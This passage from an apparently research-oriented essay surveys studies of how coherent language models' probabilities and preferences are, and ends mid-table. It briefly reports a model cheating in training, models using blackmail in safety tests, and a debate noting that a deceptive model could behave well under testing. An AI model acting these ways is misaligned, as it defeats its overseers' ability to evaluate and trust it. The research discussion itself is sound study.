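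In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the three conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection in a way that includes breeding, but draws a conclusion that follows only for blind selection. They compare current AI systems to domesticated animals because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. They don't think this makes AI safe, since people also breed fighting dogs. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they began to copy themselves and compete without human control.

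Hendrycks could reply that competition leaves developers with little choice. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation became safer in a competitive market because passengers and regulators demanded safety. They admit that AI is harder to control, partly because developers understand little of how their models work. But they note that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genetics. They also mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. A farmer who selects for size and yield won't select against poison until somebody falls ill.

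Boudry and Friederich are right that we can't tell from the three conditions alone what AI systems will be like. We also need to know what earns a high score. But developers can choose a score carefully and still get behaviour they didn't want, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating suggests. Their foresight is most useful when they can recognise a problem and change the training, as Anthropic did after the blackmail tests. No Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in those tests.

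This matters for coherence because developers, unlike natural selection, can look for an inconsistency and penalise it before it causes harm. Damani and colleagues did something similar when they scored confidence figures that the usual reward ignored.

### Is trained overconfidence an adaptive misbelief?

For a model that guesses, as for Stich's rats, one kind of mistake has such minor consequences that behaviour can succeed even if it is usually mistaken. A rat that avoids a harmless flavour loses only a meal, and a model that gives a wrong answer scores no worse than one that declines to answer.

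But the right-or-wrong grade depends only on the answer, so a model with a credence of 0.3 in its guess scores the same as a certain model that gives the same answer. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett use "misbelief" for a false belief, and they count one as adaptive only if the belief itself is useful, not if it is a side effect of something else that is useful. The model in Damani and colleagues' experiment got no reward for claiming to be certain, so its overconfidence doesn't meet that standard.

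Preference tuning could produce a closer parallel. If raters prefer confident responses to equally accurate cautious ones, training rewards the model for overstating its confidence. But this may be more like bluffing than false belief, in the way that a cat can raise its fur to look bigger without having to believe that it is big.

Some false beliefs might also help an agent by making it try harder, as when an optimistic person persists with a difficult problem. If overconfidence had helped the model in this way, removing it should have lowered the model's accuracy. Accuracy was only slightly lower with the Brier penalty than without it, at 62.1% versus 63.0% on the paragraph questions and 72.7% versus 72.9% on the maths problems. But the model was small and the tasks were short. Overconfidence could matter more in work that takes hours and offers many chances to give up.

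## How coherent are the probabilities that language models give?

Language models often give incoherent probabilities when asked related questions in separate conversations. The best current models come close to coherence on some tests, and models that forecast more accurately tend to be more coherent. But this correlation doesn't show that training for accuracy produces coherence, because more accurate models also differ in many other ways. In the most direct test of whether it does, training a model for accuracy made it slightly more consistent overall, but less consistent in the probabilities it gave to events and their negations.

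### A pull towards the middle

The early evidence comes from models released in 2023. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and three other models about 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. For rain and cold, for example, they asked separately for the probability of each, of both, of either, and of each without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as the probability of rain, plus the probability of cold without rain, minus the probability of rain or cold.

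For all four models, as for people, the more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones, the further the sums were above zero. Shifting every answer towards 0.5 would produce this pattern. Suppose a model starts with coherent probabilities of 0.4 for rain, 0.3 for cold without rain and 0.7 for rain or cold, but moves each answer a fifth of the way to 0.5. Its answers become 0.42, 0.34 and 0.66, and the first two minus the third is 0.10 instead of zero. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models, like people, may combine limited evidence about each event with a prior expectation about probabilities in general.

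The larger models came closer to coherence, but none was fully coherent. A researcher who asked only about events and their negations could have overlooked the problem, because a model with this bias would give probabilities of 0.42 for rain and 0.58 for no rain, which add up to 1.

### Turning inconsistency into a profit

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten checks and measured each failure by the profit a trader could make from it. They treated a model's forecasts as market prices. A trader who moves a price from *p* to *p*′ receives ln(*p*′/*p*) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) dollars if it doesn't, and pays when the amount is negative.

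The forecaster in the first section gave rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain a probability of 0.2. The trader does best by changing these prices to 0.857 and 0.143.

| | From the price of rain | From the price of no rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it rains | −$0.049 | +$0.069 | +$0.02 |
| If it stays dry | +$0.357 | −$0.336 | +$0.02 |

The guaranteed profit of $0.02 equals the amount by which these coherent credences would lower her logarithmic penalty. The measure therefore shows the guaranteed gain in accuracy that a forecaster could get by correcting a whole set of forecasts.

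Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least $0.01, which is roughly what a forecaster loses by assigning a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. They tested most of their models on 5,000 sets of related questions, some from prediction markets and some based on news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed many of them.

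| What coherence requires | Failures on market questions | Failures on news questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 27% | 18% |
| "A and B" is no more likely than either one, and no less likely than the two together allow | 24% | 23% |
| P(A) × P(B if A) equals P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

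Models that gave away more profit also tended to have worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. It was 0.92 and 0.71 for the check on conditional probabilities in the last row, but 0.60 and −0.36 for negation, so consistency about negation was an unreliable guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues point out that they tested few models and that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate.

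They also tested whether making forecasts more consistent would make them more accurate. They put GPT-4o-mini inside a program that asked it a related question, calculated the trader's best prices and returned the corrected forecast. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

This is compatible with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a lower total penalty across the forecasts but not a lower penalty on each one. If it rains, a forecaster who moves from 0.9 to 0.857 does worse on "Will it rain?" and better on "Will it stay dry?". The program returned only the answer to the original question.

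### Current models and stock returns

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models a stock's returns over 60 days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session. They did this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

The measure of incoherence is the largest profit a trader can guarantee when the bets total $1. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the next and 0.8167 to the two together, when the combined probability should have been their sum, 0.7833. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each of the two ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the combination makes $0.011 whatever happens. A guaranteed profit of $0.01 means that changes of at most one percentage point to each forecast could make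 them all coherent.

The average profit ranged from $0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, to $0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. GPT-OSS-120B was released in August 2025, yet it was more coherent than newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, at least with each provider's default settings. Some of the newer models may have seen news from the test period in training, which could have improved their accuracy scores.

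Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. It gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time, and averaging the five attempts reduced the profit only modestly. Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The model became less coherent when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. Telling it to count how many past returns fell in each range also made it less coherent, perhaps because it didn't count the same way in every session. Giving it the counts made it more coherent.

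When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one session, the profit fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. So the model can give coherent forecasts when it considers the events together, but its answers from separate sessions may be inconsistent with each other. They ran these further experiments only on that model, and other subjects may be harder than a single day's stock return.

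### Noise or systematic incoherence?

A model whose answers vary slightly each time will look incoherent even if they are coherent on average. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separates this noise from lasting inconsistency in seven current models.

In one of Potash's questions, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from their past reports how careful they are. The correct probability that the plant will close is 0.307. The probability that a particular newspaper is careful is 0.258, and the plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. These figures are consistent because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asks a model for each figure separately and compares its direct answer for the chance of closure with the one its other answers imply.

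He asks some questions in three wordings. If the direct answer is too high by 0.5 with one wording, too low by 0.5 with another and exactly right with the third, the discrepancy looks like noise. If it is too high by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, rewording won't remove the discrepancy. Averaging three answers still leaves a third of the noise variance, so he subtracts this when estimating the persistent part.

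The table gives his results in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

| Model | Average discrepancy | Noise from rewording | Persistent discrepancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
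| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average discrepancy, but averaging over several wordings would remove more of GLM's. DeepSeek was almost exactly right on most questions and consistently wrong on a few.

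The estimates of persistent discrepancy come from only 83 comparisons, so they are imprecise. The wordings were also very similar, for example "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that bigger changes to a question could reveal more variation.

All seven models were nearly coherent on most questions that stated every probability and only required a calculation. They did worse when they had to interpret words such as "usually" and combine several claims. The direction of the errors also differed between models. Claude Haiku's direct answers were too high on average compared with its other answers, while Gemini's were too low, so these models don't share one human-like bias of the kind Zhu and Griffiths found.

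For every model, the more incoherent answers tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two conflicting answers to the same question can't both be right. Longer reasoning didn't seem to improve coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and when the same model reasoned for longer about one wording than another, its answers were no more coherent.

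### Revising beliefs

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models update their probabilities by Bayes' rule when given new evidence. They used models from five families that had only been pre-trained, and measured the probabilities of pieces of text instead of asking the models to state probabilities as numbers. For example, they compared the probabilities a model gave to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after "My favourite author is", with and without an earlier remark that the speaker prefers social observers.

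Suppose a model at first considers the two authors equally likely, and gives the remark four times as much probability from someone whose favourite is Austen. Bayes' rule then requires odds of 4 to 1 in favour of Austen, or a probability of 80%. In general,

log of the new odds − log of the old odds = log of the likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is 4 in this example. Imran and colleagues calculated both sides for 6,460 combinations and measured how strongly they were correlated. The formula doesn't hold automatically for a language model, because the two sides come from texts that put the author and the remark in a different order.

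The correlation rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with almost 15 billion parameters. It was also higher for models that did better on each of six common benchmarks, though this relationship was statistically significant for only four of them. Training the same model for longer had no clear effect.

However, a model that always moved half as far as it should would have a perfect correlation. All the models moved too little, and the largest Qwen model moved about 48% as far as it should on average. In the example, that would give Austen a probability of about 66% instead of 80%. Noise in the measured likelihoods also flattens the fitted line, so it may explain part of the shortfall. Imran and colleagues report that an earlier study by Fluri and others found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and they think this may be because that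 study measured the size of the errors. Their own result supports the claim that larger models respond more to the right evidence, but not the claim that they follow Bayes' rule closely.

A model's answers can also agree with Bayes' rule without showing much about how well it weighs uncertain evidence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated psychology experiments with GPT-4o and Claude and found that the models' final beliefs were close to those Bayes' rule implied from their own earlier answers. But in one of the experiments, at least 95% of each model's likelihood ratios were infinite, meaning that the model considered the evidence impossible under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires complete certainty whatever the starting belief.

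### From probabilities to actions

A model could state coherent probabilities but not act on them. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found that models' bets did not always match their stated probabilities.

One reason for such a mismatch is that a decision's wording affects how a model applies its belief. Suppose closing a road is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 20%. Describing the same costs in different words shouldn't change that threshold. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimated the thresholds implied by models' choices and found that weaker models' thresholds shifted between equivalent descriptions, while those of the strongest models shifted little. Even the weaker models' choices varied systematically with something like a degree of belief, though not exactly with the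 probability they stated.

Another possibility is that the stated probability isn't what the model really believes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test for this. If a stated probability fully captured the belief behind an action, knowing the action would not help us predict the outcome any better. Suppose a model gives each of 100 firms a 30% chance of failing but refuses to lend to 40 of them. If those 40 fail more often than the rest, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out.

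Reasoning before acting can bring an agent's actions closer to its beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) decoded agents' beliefs and compared their actions with those that the beliefs would favour. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, although the decoded beliefs became less certain. For an agent that trades or works on its own, this match matters as much as coherence among its stated probabilities, because it can lose something only through its actions.

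### Does training for accuracy improve consistency?

Testing whether accuracy training produces coherence requires comparing the same model before and after that training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen3-8B in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025). They trained it on about 52,000 questions that another model had written from news articles. Most of these questions asked for the name of a person or place, and Qwen3-8B gave one answer to each, along with its confidence in that answer. They also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website.

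On the news questions, the model's reward was the Brier-based score that Damani and colleagues used, plus an extra point for a right answer. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still earned the most reward on average by stating its actual confidence. The extra point also gave the model more reason to attempt hard questions, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right earned 0.11 on average instead of 0.01. With the Brier-based score alone, a model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

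The training improved the model's forecasts. On 302 new questions, its Brier-based score beat that of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. Chandak and colleagues then used Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks to compare the trained model with the original on yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028. The training reward did not include consistency.

| Check | Trader's profit before training | After training | Change |
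|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| A implies B | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Same question in other words | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Conditional probability | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| An event and its negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% on the profit measure and 19% on a second measure, but the detailed results in its appendix show average improvements of only 15% and 4%. The second measure is based on how far the forecasts are from those of a coherent forecaster who estimates each probability from random samples. On this measure, consistency about negation got worse by 37%.

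The decline on negation is large in practical terms. A trader could make a profit of 0.043 from a model that gave an event 50% and its negation 70%, and a profit of 0.063 from one that gave them 50% and 74%.

The training did little to reward improvement here directly, because each news question came from a different article and the reward never compared a forecast with the forecast for the opposite event. As an earlier section explained, the dominance theorem applies to training only if related credences are scored together. Training on separate questions could even make forecasts for an event and its negation less consistent. If most of the yes-or-no training questions had the answer "No", for example, a model could lower its penalty by leaning towards "No" on every question, including pairs that negate each other.

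The better results on "and", implication and rewording suggest that some consistency carries over without a direct reward. Damani and colleagues also found that a Brier penalty brought a model's total confidence in rival answers closer to 1, though most successfully on the kind of question it was trained on. But Chandak and colleagues compared one original model with one trained version, so differences between training runs could account for some of the changes. The average improvement of 15% is weak evidence that accuracy training makes models more coherent in general. The negation results are stronger evidence that a model can become considerably more accurate without becoming consistent in every simple way.

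### Training for consistency itself

Developers can also include consistency in the score. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a method in which a model receives a group of related questions, along with earlier forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revises the forecasts. The training loss has three parts with roughly equal weight: the Brier score, a penalty for inconsistency, and a penalty for moving far from the earlier forecasts. For an event and its negation, the inconsistency penalty is proportional to the square of the difference between 1 and the sum of the two credences. Credences of 0.9 and 0.2 sum to 1.1, so the penalty is proportional to 0.1² = 0.01.

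The inconsistency penalty can be calculated without knowing outcomes, so the method can use invented questions. The other parts of the loss are important because a model can easily be consistent without forecasting well. A model that answered 50% to every question would have no inconsistency on negation, but it would have a worse Brier score and its answers would be far from any confident earlier forecasts.

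*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) likewise proposes Dutch books as a training objective, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding a model according to the profit a trader could make from a whole set of its forecasts. GPT-OSS-120B's near-perfect coherence when it saw all 14 events at once gives some reason to think this could work, though the model would have to learn to consider related events even when a user asks about only one. But in Paleka and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o-mini, correcting some inconsistencies didn't reliably reduce the others.

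## Are the preferences of more capable models more consistent?

Large language models choose between very different outcomes more consistently than small ones do. But when researchers make one of the outcomes slightly better or worse, even capable models often reverse their choices, and larger models are not reliably better than smaller ones. Other researchers have found that larger models' errors are sometimes more scattered. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

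### Fitting a ranking to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. For each pair, the model had to say which state of the world it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

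They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Suppose *x* has an average utility of 1.0, *y* has an average of 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.125. The difference between the averages is 0.5 and the square root is also 0.5, so the model should choose *x* with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. A program adjusts the averages and variances until these probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible. If the result also predicts choices that the program hasn't seen, a single ranking describes the model well.

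The fit improved and preference cycles became rarer as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, compared with the 25% that random choice would produce. The largest models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as maximising expected utility requires.

The larger models may have produced fewer cycles because they followed their rankings more reliably, as the marmosets did when they were hungry, and not because their rankings were better organised. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three outcomes, but in each pair it chooses the higher one only 70% of the time. Its choices will form a cycle 21% of the time. If it chooses the higher one 99% of the time, with the same ranking, cycles fall to 1%. Some of the comparisons were also easy, such as receiving $10 versus an asteroid impact, and a model hardly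 needs a refined set of values to rank those.

Newer models pass this test too. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven of them, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the unseen choices, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. Individual models averaged between 93.4% and 95.6%, and Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, scored 93.6%. The test is therefore of little use for telling which current models are more consistent.

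### When a model always answers "A"

Models sometimes choose an option because of its position. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option. The larger Llama 3.3 70B favored the first option less strongly, and GPT-4o showed little or no sign of this bias.

Mazeika and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over both orders. If a model answers "A" in both orders, it has chosen each outcome half the time, and they record a 50% preference. They argue that such a model is expressing indifference, since it has to pick one. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000. It always chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting unseen choices.

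This shows that the model's answers depend on the options as well as their position, but not that the model is indifferent. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders when the sum was $2,000 or $5,000, it might be like the woman who wasn't indifferent between two jobs even though an extra $100 didn't settle her choice. Or it might have a weak preference that its habit of answering "A" outweighs. Testing more sums would help distinguish these explanations.

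Averaging is a reasonable way to find out what a model prefers overall. But it also hides an inconsistency that matters in practice, because people normally ask a model to choose only once, with the options in one order.

### Improving one option step by step

Many sets of choices fit some ranking, so a harder test is whether the ranking extends to new options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by changing one feature of an outcome at a time. Suppose a model prefers a generator to a bicycle, and a better generator to the ordinary one. It should then prefer the better generator to the bicycle. If it chooses the bicycle instead, its preferences form a cycle.

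They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Human reviewers and GPT-5.5 checked the results, leaving 100 series of seven versions. Each model compared every version with the same 30 statements, in 20 trials per pair, half in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven versions in a series over one of the statements. They counted a curve as ordered if it never fell from one version to the next better one.

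The table shows the share of ordered curves, and the share in which a statistical test found a clear trend across the seven versions.

| Model | Ordered, reasoning off | Ordered, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
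| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Letting the models reason before answering produced many more ordered curves in the GPT-5.4 family. It made little difference to Claude and Nemotron, and GLM did worse with it. The instructions differed slightly with and without reasoning, so reasoning may not explain the whole change.

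Size did not predict the share of ordered curves. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the standard GPT-5.4 in both settings, and the much older Llama 3.1 8B, with 60.0%, did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model to imitate a larger one may make the small model's values more coherent. They didn't test this, which would require comparing the same small model with and without such training.

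### How much does a broken curve mean?

A curve counts as ordered only if none of its six steps is a fall. If a model got each step right 95% of the time, independently, only 0.95⁶ = 74% of its curves would be ordered, about the same as GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning on. By the same calculation, the 41.3% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning corresponds to getting about 86% of steps right. The share of ordered curves therefore makes these models look much more erratic than they are, though a coherent agent would do better.

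Random variation could also make some curves fall where they should rise. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of choosing one version and a 50% chance of choosing the next, better one. With 20 independent trials for each, the model would choose the better version fewer times in about a third of experiments.

Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to 0. But repeated trials then mostly give the same answer, so twenty trials may contain little more information than one in each order. A temperature of 0 also exaggerates small differences. A model with a 51% probability of choosing an answer gives it every time, and if different wording lowers that probability to 49%, the answer reverses in every trial. Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which the same wording effect would change the frequency of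 that answer by only two percentage points.

Less strict measures show that the models do respond to the improvements. Ajayi and colleagues fitted each set of seven results with the closest curve that never reverses direction. The fit averaged 0.93 (1 is perfect) across the 16 model settings they tested, and 77% of curves had a clear trend. They also used part of the data to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the model chose the version from the series and one in which it didn't, the prediction rated that choice as more likely in the first trial about 92% of the time. After they shuffled the labels of the seven versions, this fell to 66%.

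The strict measure counts a flat curve as ordered because it never falls. A flat curve can be sensible, since a model should choose even the worst generator every time if the alternative is an asteroid impact. But such a curve doesn't show whether the model detects improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most ordered curves with reasoning on, yet fewer clear trends than any other model in the table. Of its curves, 80.1% were ordered but only 58.0% had a clear trend, so at least 22% were ordered without one. For GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, at least 61% of curves had a clear trend but also a reversal.

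Reasoning reduced the share of clear trends in all six models. This may be because a model that reasons settles on a general judgement, such as that saving lives matters more than money, and applies it to all seven versions. Some of the apparent improvement from reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves. A fairer comparison would count ordered curves only among the curves that change.

Ajayi and colleagues have a good answer to the concern that the model that wrote the versions and the model that checked them could share a mistaken view of what counts as better. They asked the tested models to compare the versions in each series directly, and the models' choices matched the intended order between 90.8% and 99.4% of the time. GPT-5.4 with reasoning on made about 25 errors in 4,200 comparisons. Even if all of these were between neighbouring versions, it ordered neighbours correctly about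 98% of the time. Many of its reversals therefore conflict with its own direct comparisons.

Neighbouring versions of the same thing may still differ too little to affect a choice between quite different things. For example, a shopper can see that one torch is slightly brighter than another without this affecting whether she buys a torch or an umbrella.

The results also varied widely by topic. Without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species were ordered, compared with 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data. However, only four of the 100 series were about life and species, three about personal freedom, and one about religion, so a single badly chosen series could account for the result on religion.

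### The same model in other settings

A model may rank outcomes consistently when asked in one way, but rank them differently when asked in another. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions, added typing errors, renamed the options or put long software logs before them, and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still gave outcomes similar utilities. But none of these changes is a reason to rank the outcomes differently. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the context in which models were deployed altered how they ranked countries.

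Instructions can also replace a model's ranking altogether. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to act as a student and make the most budget-friendly choice, and price alone predicted its choices. The model was consistent within the role, but its ranking came from the instructions, so we can't assume that it would keep that ranking in its next conversation.

The form of the question matters too. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that its answer to a direct question may be a denial that it values one country's people above another's. So a fitted ranking can describe a model's choices between "A" and "B" without matching its answers in conversation.

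A model's judgements can also agree on which of two things is worth more but not on how much more. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge how much a person would pay for things. If someone would pay $300 for a bicycle and $200 for a tent, they should be willing to pay up to $100 to swap the tent for the bicycle. A model that puts this figure at $40 still ranks the bicycle above the tent, but its three figures fit no single set of values. Ford and colleagues found that one utility function could not faithfully summarise the models' judgements. These judgements were about other people's preferences, so they are not direct evidence of the models' own.

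Models' preferences may also have limited influence on what they do. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour, even though the utilities fit the models' choices very well. A consistent ranking of outcomes is much less useful for predicting an agent's actions if the agent doesn't use the ranking when it acts.

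### Do errors repeat or scatter?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied something different. They asked models the same questions many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 11 once and 13 once. Its average answer is 12, so the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 1. They add up to 5, the average squared error. Hägele and colleagues used similar formulas for multiple-choice questions and for tests that a model's code passes or fails.

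They call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. In the example it is 1/5, or 20%. If the model had answered 9 and 11, its answers would have been more accurate and no more spread out, but its error-incoherence would have been 100%, because its average would have been exactly right.

A model can even become less variable while its error-incoherence rises. A model with a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 25%. A better model with a total error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 80%. The better model has slightly less variance and almost none of the first model's bias, so variance makes up most of its error.

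Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were more scattered among attempts with longer than usual reasoning than among shorter ones, though accuracy was about the same.

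The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed flat or rose with size, though the results were noisy. Both bias and variance fell as size increased, but on hard questions variance fell more slowly than bias.

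Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to copy the steps of an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models got larger, their ability to identify the right point improved faster than their ability to reach it consistently, so variance made up more of their remaining error.

Averaging several attempts can reduce variance. In theory, averaging four attempts would reduce the better model's variance from 0.08 to 0.02 and leave its squared bias at 0.02, so its error-incoherence would fall to 50%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that variance falls in this way for o4-mini, but they point out that an agent often can't undo an action and try again. A larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which makes it unlikely that more reasoning always increases error-incoherence.

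### The argument over what scattered errors imply

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently instead of steadily pursuing a wrong goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents. This conclusion drew strong criticism on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objected that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model with almost no bias and a tiny variance is highly error-incoherent even though it is hardly ever wrong, and a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this measure. He also thought the paper emphasised the less common results. For another family of models, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions.

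One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on RobertM's post that calling the measure "coherence" had confused readers, and that parts of an accompanying blog post were sloppy. The paper's summary on the ICLR 2026 website used "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". But the author defended the main argument, which is that an AI system secretly pursuing its own goal would keep causing the same unwanted outcome, so its failures would show up as bias. If errors are mostly variance, harmful behaviour is less likely to add up across many copies of the model or over a long time.

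That is right for a system that pursues its goal while someone is measuring it. RobertM replies that a deceptive system could behave well during tests, so that only its honest mistakes would count as error. Its error-incoherence could then be high, and the measurement would leave out the behaviour that matters most. Researchers can use the split between bias and variance to describe the failures they observe, but not to determine whether they have observed the important ones.

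*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about reasoning length. It argues that a brief look at a question may suggest only one plausible answer, while a longer analysis can support several. Attempts that happen to run long would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. This explanation is plausible, and comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule it out. It weakens the claim that long reasoning makes models incoherent, but anyone relying on a model for long tasks would still have to expect varied errors.

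*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts that finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that varying one's behaviour can also be the best policy. For example, someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors is easy to beat. This doesn't affect questions with a single right answer, but it limits what we could learn from the measure about an agent that competes with others.

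### Which findings really conflict?

The three measures can give opposite verdicts on the same model, as these imaginary cases show.

| Model | Fit to one ranking | Ordered curves | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
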